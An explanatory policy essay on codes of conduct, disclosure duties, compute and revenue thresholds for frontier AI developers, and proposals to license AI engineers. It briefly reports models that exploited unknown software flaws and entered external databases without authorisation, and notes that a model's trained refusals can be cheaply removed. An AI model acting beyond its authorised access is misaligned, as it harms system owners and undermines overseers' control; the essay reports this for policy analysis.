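# Codes of conduct and transparency duties for organisations with large computing and data resources

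## Why duties are proposed for organisations with large computing and data resources

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few organisations can build one. Legislators, academics and some of the companies themselves have proposed that these organisations follow written rules of conduct and give outsiders specified information about their work, much as drug makers, banks and nuclear operators already do. The European Union, California and New York have put parts of the proposal into law.

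### What training a large model takes

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training material well: text for the most part, but also code and images. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For text models a rule of thumb gives about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

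6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Work on that scale requires many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Companies get the data by crawling the web, making deals with publishers and data vendors, and paying people to write or grade examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent, and finds that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Besides training, companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

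Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The organisations that use the chips often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. The chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing capacity together probably used less than half of the world total, so organisations that train no frontier models also have a great deal of computing power.

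### The argument for special duties

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its own tests show that the model can break into a widely used kind of server software. Nobody outside knows about the tests, and the company expects a rival to release something similar soon. The case for placing special duties on such a company runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations that build the most capable models can cause large harms.
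2. They know far more about the risks than anyone outside.
3. Competition rewards them for moving fast and keeping quiet.
4. Outsiders therefore need a right to information, and a standard by which to judge it.

Sceptics are most likely to deny the claim about large harms. The best-known evidence for it came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided against a general release. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could strengthen their defences first.

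Cybersecurity experts agreed that these abilities mattered, but Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that not all of them accepted the most alarming claims. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that surveys of American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no rise in the share experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. This gives the doubters some support, because it is evidence against a wave of attacks on ordinary people by the autumn. The surveys are weaker evidence about rare and very large harms, which they would detect only afterwards, and they cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with good safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which models have already exploited previously unknown flaws and got into external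 databases without authorisation, so the current dispute is about how large the harms will be and how soon they will come.

The claim that the companies know more than anyone else is harder to dispute. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this information stays inside the company. In most fields, outside scientists could fill part of the gap by repeating the work. Here that is too expensive, which is why the argument applies particularly to organisations with large resources.

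The problem arises even for training compute, which is a single number. Meta published the figures needed for the multiplication above. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, Epoch AI had to estimate compute from the models' scores on standard tests. It used models of known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2. Some legal duties begin at a set amount of training compute, so errors of this size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

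Outsiders learn least about a model when a company uses it only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders then miss the information that comes from customers, reviewers and researchers probing a released model. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols and results the manufacturer must submit before and during testing.

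In the example, the company has test results that the people running the server software lack. This advantage is limited, because even developers do not understand their models very well. The *International AI Safety Report* states that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output, and that tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

A company may also profit from the gap. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give examples from tobacco and oil in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned. Tobacco companies funded public statements stressing doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and the first American rule on the subject, in 1966, required only a single cautious line on the packet. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the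 company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The Mythos announcement partly supports their caution, because Anthropic told the public while the tobacco companies did not publicise their cancer research, but the decision to do so was Anthropic's own.

The claim that competition reduces safety is uncertain. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and much of the damage from a cyberattack falls on people who never bought the model. In the opinion of one of the 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), market forces would push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counters that competition does not always reduce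 safety, because liability and the commercial value of a reliable product can offset the pressure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that thorough safety documentation gives responsible companies an advantage by lowering their exposure to lawsuits. But the same paper complains that companies' practices are opaque, which suggests that this advantage is not yet large enough to change what most of them do.

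Even if the premises hold, information alone would not be enough. If the company announced that its model had broken into 30 of 100 test servers, most readers would not know whether that was alarming or ordinary, or what a careful company would do next. This is why there are also calls for a standard, though legislators are not yet well placed to write a detailed one. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave society exposed. They present California's law as a way to ease this dilemma, because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state learns enough to write better rules later.

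### Code of conduct, disclosure duty, audit and licence

Calls to regulate AI companies often run together four instruments that would do quite different things to the company in the example.

A code of conduct is a written set of rules for how members of a profession or firms in an industry should behave. It may or may not have legal force. A code might require the company to test for hacking ability before release, to warn the makers of the server software, and to hold the model back until its safeguards work. Several developers have written such rules for themselves in published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. For instance, under version 1.1 of its framework, which covers cybersecurity among other risks, Meta does not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold.

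A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to the public, a regulator or customers. It does not restrict a company's other conduct, so a company could publish a model's alarming test results in full, release the model the same afternoon, and still comply. Supporters of disclosure rely on other people to react, such as software makers who repair affected server software, customers who hesitate, or a legislator who takes an interest.

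In an audit, outsiders check a company's claims or conduct against evidence. Auditors would obtain the model and the test records, rerun some of the break-ins and see whether the promised safeguards exist. Their report does not by itself stop a release. They need a code or the company's own statements to audit against, and they also need records. According to Kierans and colleagues, aviation developers must document their software and keep it traceable throughout its life cycle, which makes audits by the American and European aviation authorities possible.

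A licence is permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and the authority can withdraw it. Without one, the company may not release the model, and to get one it must persuade the authority that the model is safe enough. Under the other instruments, somebody else has to show that the model is dangerous. The three weeks become however long the authority takes. This makes a licence the strongest of the instruments, but also the one that does the most harm if the authority gets it wrong. A model that can break into server software can also find security flaws for people who want to repair them, and a mistaken refusal keeps the model from them as well as from attackers.

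In practice the instruments combine. A licensing authority would normally want disclosures and audits before granting a licence, and would need some sort of code on which to base its decision.

### From self-regulation to statute

Choosing an instrument leaves open who writes and enforces the rules. In self-regulation, an industry or a company does both. The decision about Mythos was self-regulation because Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and chose who could use the model. Anthropic also spoke with US officials, but it presented the decision not to release as its own.

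In co-regulation, industry helps to write the rules and the government backs them by law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice roughly fits this description, since companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Government control is greatest when a legislature writes the duty into statute, as California did with SB 53, its law on frontier models.

An audit can fall anywhere on the scale from voluntary to statutory, because a company can choose to hire an evaluator or a law can require it to. A true licence is at the statutory end, because only the state can forbid the activity to everyone without one. A company that chooses to publish test results is making a voluntary disclosure, which it can later stop.

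Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States through the law of negligence. A court asks what reasonable care required, and a company cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In 1932, for example, the owners of a tugboat lost a case because it had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank. By the same reasoning, if the company in the example skipped a hacking test that a well-known standard recommends, the victim of an attack could cite the standard in court. The victim would first have to connect the attack to the model, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. A lawsuit would also come only after the attack had done its damage.

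### Telling the public and telling a regulator

Full publication would be a mistake in the example, because a report explaining exactly how the model got into the server software would show others how to do the same. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore proposes high-level summaries for the public and fuller confidential reports for regulators or trusted evaluators. The company would tell the public that its model has strong hacking abilities and what safeguards it has added, and would give the test records to the regulator.

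Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure where there is a choice, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. When disclosure is confidential, outsiders also cannot tell what the regulator received or whether anyone acted on it. The regulator may not receive much, since Kwon and Casper read the California and New York laws as requiring confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data.

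For many of the flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. Once a repair is available, Anthropic can reveal the details, and readers can confirm that it has not altered them since April. This establishes what the company knew and when, without helping attackers, but only for the facts that the company chose to hash.

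## Which organisations the duties would cover

Each of these duties needs a rule for deciding which organisations it covers. "Large computing and data resources" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have set numerical thresholds for the computation used to develop a model, a company's revenue and its spending on AI. They have not set a threshold for data.

### The thresholds in current law

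The EU AI Act assigns duties to developers according to the models they build. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it matches them. Developers cannot contest the presumption by pointing to safeguards, because in the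 Commission's view a dangerous model with safeguards still poses the risk that the duties exist to control.

The American state laws set one threshold for the computation used to train a model and another for the company's revenue. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates (firms under the same control) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds. So does a law that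 the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, though according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) many of its duties begin only in 2028.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a spending test. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee the same day. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts the developers above it by size, counting affiliates and looking back over 36 months. A "very large" developer has revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. Only this tier would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, although part of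 that paid for serving customers.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | over 10^25 FLOP | no test |
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | over 10^26 FLOP | no test |
| California, New York and Illinois, fuller duties | over 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | over 10^26 FLOP | over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
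| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | over 10^26 FLOP | over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months |

The company tests protect start-ups, but they also protect some organisations that are not small. Suppose a new laboratory raises $20 billion from investors, spends $12 billion of it on training models and sells nothing. In California it would have only the basic duties. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for tying coverage to research investment, but both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. With no sales, the laboratory would not even reach the "large" tier.

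The thresholds are partly the result of bargaining. California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York originally defined a large developer by its computing but switched to California's revenue test in 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

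### Working out training compute

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a quick answer for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is well above the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model would have passed the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to pass the American one.

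A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its examples, 20,000 of these chips would train this model in about six weeks. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move the estimate for this model across either threshold, but it easily could for a model at 9 × 10^25 operations.

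CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains why legislators like to use training compute as the measure. For a given type of model, it correlates closely with capability. It is fairly easy to define and verify, and a threshold automatically exempts small developers because they cannot afford that much compute. Developers also reserve their chips before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use. Under the EU Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished.

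Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the line has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them may come from the same few companies, so the revenue test should still limit the number of organisations with the heaviest duties.

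A fixed threshold can end up covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and can miss dangerous ones if better algorithms let developers build them below it. The European Commission can amend its threshold for either reason. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise the thresholds to exclude ordinary models but could not lower them to cover dangerous ones. A federal executive order on voluntary oversight sets no numerical threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the order leaves the choice of what to cover to the director of the National Security Agency.

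### Regulating models or regulating firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should decide what to cover by looking at companies rather than trying to identify dangerous models. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Many people had expected a giant model, but OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it beat every other frontier model at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in both subjects and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

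They also doubt that any definition of training compute would work for long. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its computing count as training? A covered model might also produce a better design for its successor, which could then be trained with too little computing to be covered. Two states could answer such questions differently, and companies would have reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

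Another argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast AI developers with drug makers, whose pills do not usually change after leaving the factory. American law accordingly regulates many banks as institutions, while it regulates each drug separately.

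Their sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered companies might then report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in anything they are training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

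The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to split the company in two. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that a split would be hard to hide with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right, and the affiliate clauses in the American laws already prevent much of this avoidance. Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about dangerous models from companies that spend little, and admit they have no very good answer. California's legislature shared this worry and included a finding in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

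Maldonado shares the complaint about compute but proposes to define frontier models by what they can do. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already pointed out that a developer can avoid duties based on such a definition by not looking for the capability. The EU's approach reduces this problem for large models because compute triggers the presumption, and a developer that wants to escape it has to supply evidence of what its model can do, which gives the developer a reason to run the tests. Developers of models below 10^25 FLOP still have an incentive not to look.

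The two sides differ less in practice than in principle, because a law can use a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulate the whole company. SB 53 partly does this. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and large frontier developers must describe their internal governance and their security for unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to their design by adding spending as a criterion, but it would still not cover a company that spends $10 billion without training a model above the compute threshold. A proposal in Lawfare would focus more on the company by making every frontier developer subject to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law.

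### Hard cases

**A model distilled from a larger one.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model above to write 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private, and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on it. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the company must also count the computing that generated the private text, but not the computing that trained the large model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8 × 10^24. The total, 9.2 × 10^24, is just under the EU line. If the company had generated twice as much text and discarded half, the total would have been about 1.7 × 10^25, because discarded text counts too.

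SB 53 has no special rule for distillation. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the legislature dropped that clause in March 2026. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would remain a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a report on a small distilled model, however capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan have the stronger argument here, because periodic reports on everything the company runs would include that model.

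**Reinforcement learning and run-time computing.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The EU, California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count this computing, so a developer can't lower its total by calling it something other than training. None of them counts the computing a model uses at run time, when it works on a user's question. A model that misses a software flaw after a minute of computing might find it if a customer pays for a week, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

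Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on compute would become less effective as developers turned away from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from bulk data. The projections of models above 10^26 FLOP suggest that very large training runs are still becoming more common. A compute threshold therefore still covers many of the strongest models, but it misses strong models that are small.

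A cloud company that trains no models could own a million AI chips and rent them all to frontier developers without owing any of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York a company that only hosts, licenses or uses other people's models is not a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not cover the cloud company either, because it applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This is partly reasonable, since the cloud company does not design the model or decide when to release it. But it does know who is renting 20,000 chips for six weeks, and only a separate duty to report computing clusters would require it to disclose that.

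The wording of the laws easily covers foreign developers of open-weight models, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. The EU Act applies wherever a developer is based, requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, and gives open models no exemption once they pose systemic risk. New York's law extends to models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which may include an open-weight model whose developer has no presence there. Compute thresholds are harder to apply, because outsiders can only roughly estimate compute that a developer hasn't disclosed. For a model near the threshold, a regulator may have to rely on what the developer reports.

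Somebody else may also change the model after downloading it. According to Freshfields, the European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who makes the model more dangerous this way would usually have none of a provider's duties.

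New York's law would not cover a government laboratory, because it applies only to nongovernmental bodies. It also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state supports. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the duties begin only when the provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission treats internal use that affects people's rights as placing a model on the market, so an agency that used its own model to decide benefit claims might be covered, while one that used its model only for physics research probably would not be. These distinctions have little to do with catastrophic risk, because a thief could do the same damage with either agency's model.

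### Why there is no threshold for data

A company with detailed records on 200 million people but no frontier model has no duties under any of these thresholds. SB 53's only criterion for data is that a model's training data be "broad". The EU Act lists dataset size among the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model, but sets no figure.

The European Commission's explanation is that compute already accounts for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, so one threshold can cover both. This is reasonable for finding capable models, and the Commission's own examples suggest that a count of tokens would do worse. One model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as another with 400 billion parameters, but used less than a two-hundredth of the compute. A third trained on 61 billion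 tokens 164 times over, so a data threshold would need a rule on whether to count that as 61 billion tokens or 10 trillion.

The American laws also differ in purpose because they concern catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. A company that only stores personal data is more likely to cause harm through surveillance, discrimination or a leak, and Maldonado argues that other laws should cover these harms. When data does contribute to catastrophic risk, its volume is a poor measure of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a weak model that contains unpublished facts about making biological weapons, and those facts might fit in a small file.

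A threshold for personal data would therefore have to come from elsewhere. One candidate is the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which places extra duties, including risk assessments and independent audits, on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Because this threshold counts users, it could miss a company that sells personal records to only a few thousand lenders and advertisers. American states such as Vermont and California instead require companies to register as data brokers if they sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, even if they are far smaller than the big platforms. But a social network that collects data from its own members and does not sell it need not register.

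Legislators could require registration from any organisation that holds identifiable records on more than a tenth of the population, which in the United States would be about 34 million people. It would make sense to count people rather than records, since one person's phone can produce thousands of location records in a month. However, a company with scattered records would have to link them to individuals to find out whether it exceeded the threshold, which would itself intrude on privacy. The threshold would also cover banks, phone companies and supermarket loyalty schemes. Most of them train no frontier models, so a duty to publish hacking tests would be useless for them. Legislators would have to write separate duties about what these organisations collect, whom they sell it to and how they protect it.

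## Licensing the people who build AI, as doctors and engineers are licensed

The thresholds in current law apply to organisations, but the most familiar codes of conduct bind individuals. A doctor who treats patients carelessly can lose the right to practise, whatever the hospital's managers wanted. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes the same for AI engineers, and Britain's chartered institute for IT wants something similar. Software engineers began arguing about licences in the 1990s, and Texas started issuing them in 1998.

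### How a licence binds its holder

In the United States only a licensed doctor may practise medicine, and a state board decides who gets a licence. Candidates must graduate from an accredited school and pass examinations, and hospitals can hire only doctors the board has licensed. This exclusive right gives the board its power, because a doctor who loses the licence can't simply move to a hospital with lower standards.

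Patients and colleagues can complain to the board. It investigates, holds a formal hearing if the complaint is serious, and lets the doctor appeal. The mildest penalties are censure, a fine or extra training. The board can also restrict a doctor to certain kinds of work, suspend the licence or revoke it.

A doctor's duty to patients outranks the employer's wishes. Sharma gives the example of a hospital that tells a doctor to see twice as many patients a day. If care would suffer badly enough to count as malpractice, the doctor can refuse. The refusal is effective because any replacement would risk the same penalty for malpractice.

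Patients can also sue for malpractice, and the court then defers to what competent members of the profession do. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may instead decide that a whole industry was careless, as one did when tugboat owners had no working radio. Sharma presents the malpractice standard as protection for careful AI engineers, including those who hold a respectable minority view. But it would also protect careless engineers if most of the field were careless, and AI engineering has had only a few years to develop good habits.

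Engineering has a narrower kind of licence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who led a study of licensing software engineers for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), describe the American system in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). A candidate usually needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience, two examinations and recommendations from licensed engineers. When a road or building design needs state approval, only the person who authorises it must hold a licence, no matter how many others worked on it. That person signs and seals the design and accepts legal liability for it. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company, so most never apply. In 2001, 10% of electrical engineers and about 40% of civil engineers had a licence.

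The seal matters most when several people could each blame another. In 1981, walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. According to Sharma, an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each person on the project was responsible only for their own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it.

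### Computing's codes, the Texas licence and the national examination

The ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. In the late 1990s, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote a joint code for software engineers. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes clauses from the 1992 code and the joint code. The 1992 code told members to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. The joint code tells software engineers to avoid misleading claims about their software and to report errors in it and in its documentation. If a company's published description of a new model omits that the model can break into server software, an engineer who knows this and keeps quiet would arguably breach the joint code.

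Mittelstadt points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that either society can at most expel a member for the breach, and the member can go on working because software engineers generally need no licence. He also finds both societies' codes short and theoretical, with little advice on particular situations. The preamble to the ACM and IEEE-CS *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns that aspirations without details can be "high sounding but empty".

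Texas tried to add the missing sanction in June 1998, when it became the first state to recognise software engineering as a discipline with its own licence, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999). Opponents wanted the state to wait for a national examination and established degree courses, but licensing went ahead. By May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers.

The ACM opposed the scheme. In May 1999 its council said licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had come too close to promoting licences. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of the council's position, recalls that the Texas board wanted to assure public safety. The ACM's advisers replied that nobody knew how to write a test that would do so, since programmers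 had nothing like a building code. The Texas scheme also applied to consultants but not to employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. ACM (2002) added that the public would take a licence as an assurance of reliable software, and that the field was too immature to give such an assurance.

Some objections were more practical. Knight and Leveson noted that the general engineering examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, and they used only multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective marking. It is hard to imagine a multiple-choice test showing whether someone can design safe aircraft software.

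Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to people who wrote software, because software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft. For a while this view seemed to be prevailing. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, expected at least ten states to require licences for some software engineers by 2013, and probably all of them within a few years.

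The national software engineering examination began in 2013. Engineering societies and the Texas board had developed it (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). By early 2018 only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, and NCEES, the council that ran it, dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blames the rule that candidates first had to pass the general engineering examination.

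A more likely explanation is that most software engineers had nothing to gain from the licence, since they worked for companies, the law exempted them, and employers did not ask for it. The failure is therefore good evidence that a voluntary licence attracts few people, but weaker evidence about a compulsory one, which nobody has tried for the engineers who build large AI models.

### An experiment on the ACM code

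Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Some of its software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not report the software to the authorities. It is unclear whether a code of ethics would have changed what they did.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer and read 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on real situations. One resembled the Volkswagen case, and another asked whether to copy a company's data to a personal drive to work at home. For each dilemma, the participant chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

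The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The researchers then compared the two groups' answers to each of the 11 dilemmas, correcting for the higher risk of finding a difference by chance when making that many comparisons.

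The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) were willing to write software that evaded the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

The code may still have a modest effect, because with groups of this size the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Nobody stood to lose a job or a licence, so the experiment is a poor test of professional discipline.

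*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the result, along with other studies, as evidence that ethical guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which likewise found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Supporters of licensing can accept these findings because they want to add enforcement.

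McNamara and colleagues also noticed that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software. This does not prove that knowing about the scandal changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. It is still a reason to teach cases as well as principles.

### Sharma's case for licensing AI engineers

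Sharma starts from the claim that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course, some within four weeks. One review examined 62 that used chest scans and found that none were fit for clinical use, because of flaws in their data and methods. A competent engineer with the power to refuse might have kept some of them out of hospitals. The claim is less convincing for frontier models, because the most important decision may be whether to release a model that works very well.

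Sharma then argues that neither the market nor the state will correct these decisions alone, partly for the familiar reasons of competition, secrecy and the difficulty of proving in court what caused an injury. Governments also cannot match the industry's salaries, and their rules go out of date. Sharma's example is the compute threshold, which at first missed models that were already causing harm.

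Engineers, by contrast, understand the systems, and many want to build them responsibly, but they lack protection when an employer tells them to cut corners. If the profession decided that nobody should publish the parameters of highly capable models, Sharma argues, Meta could not make its engineers do it, because publishing them would be malpractice. Engineers could also invoke professional rules to share safety information with people at other companies.

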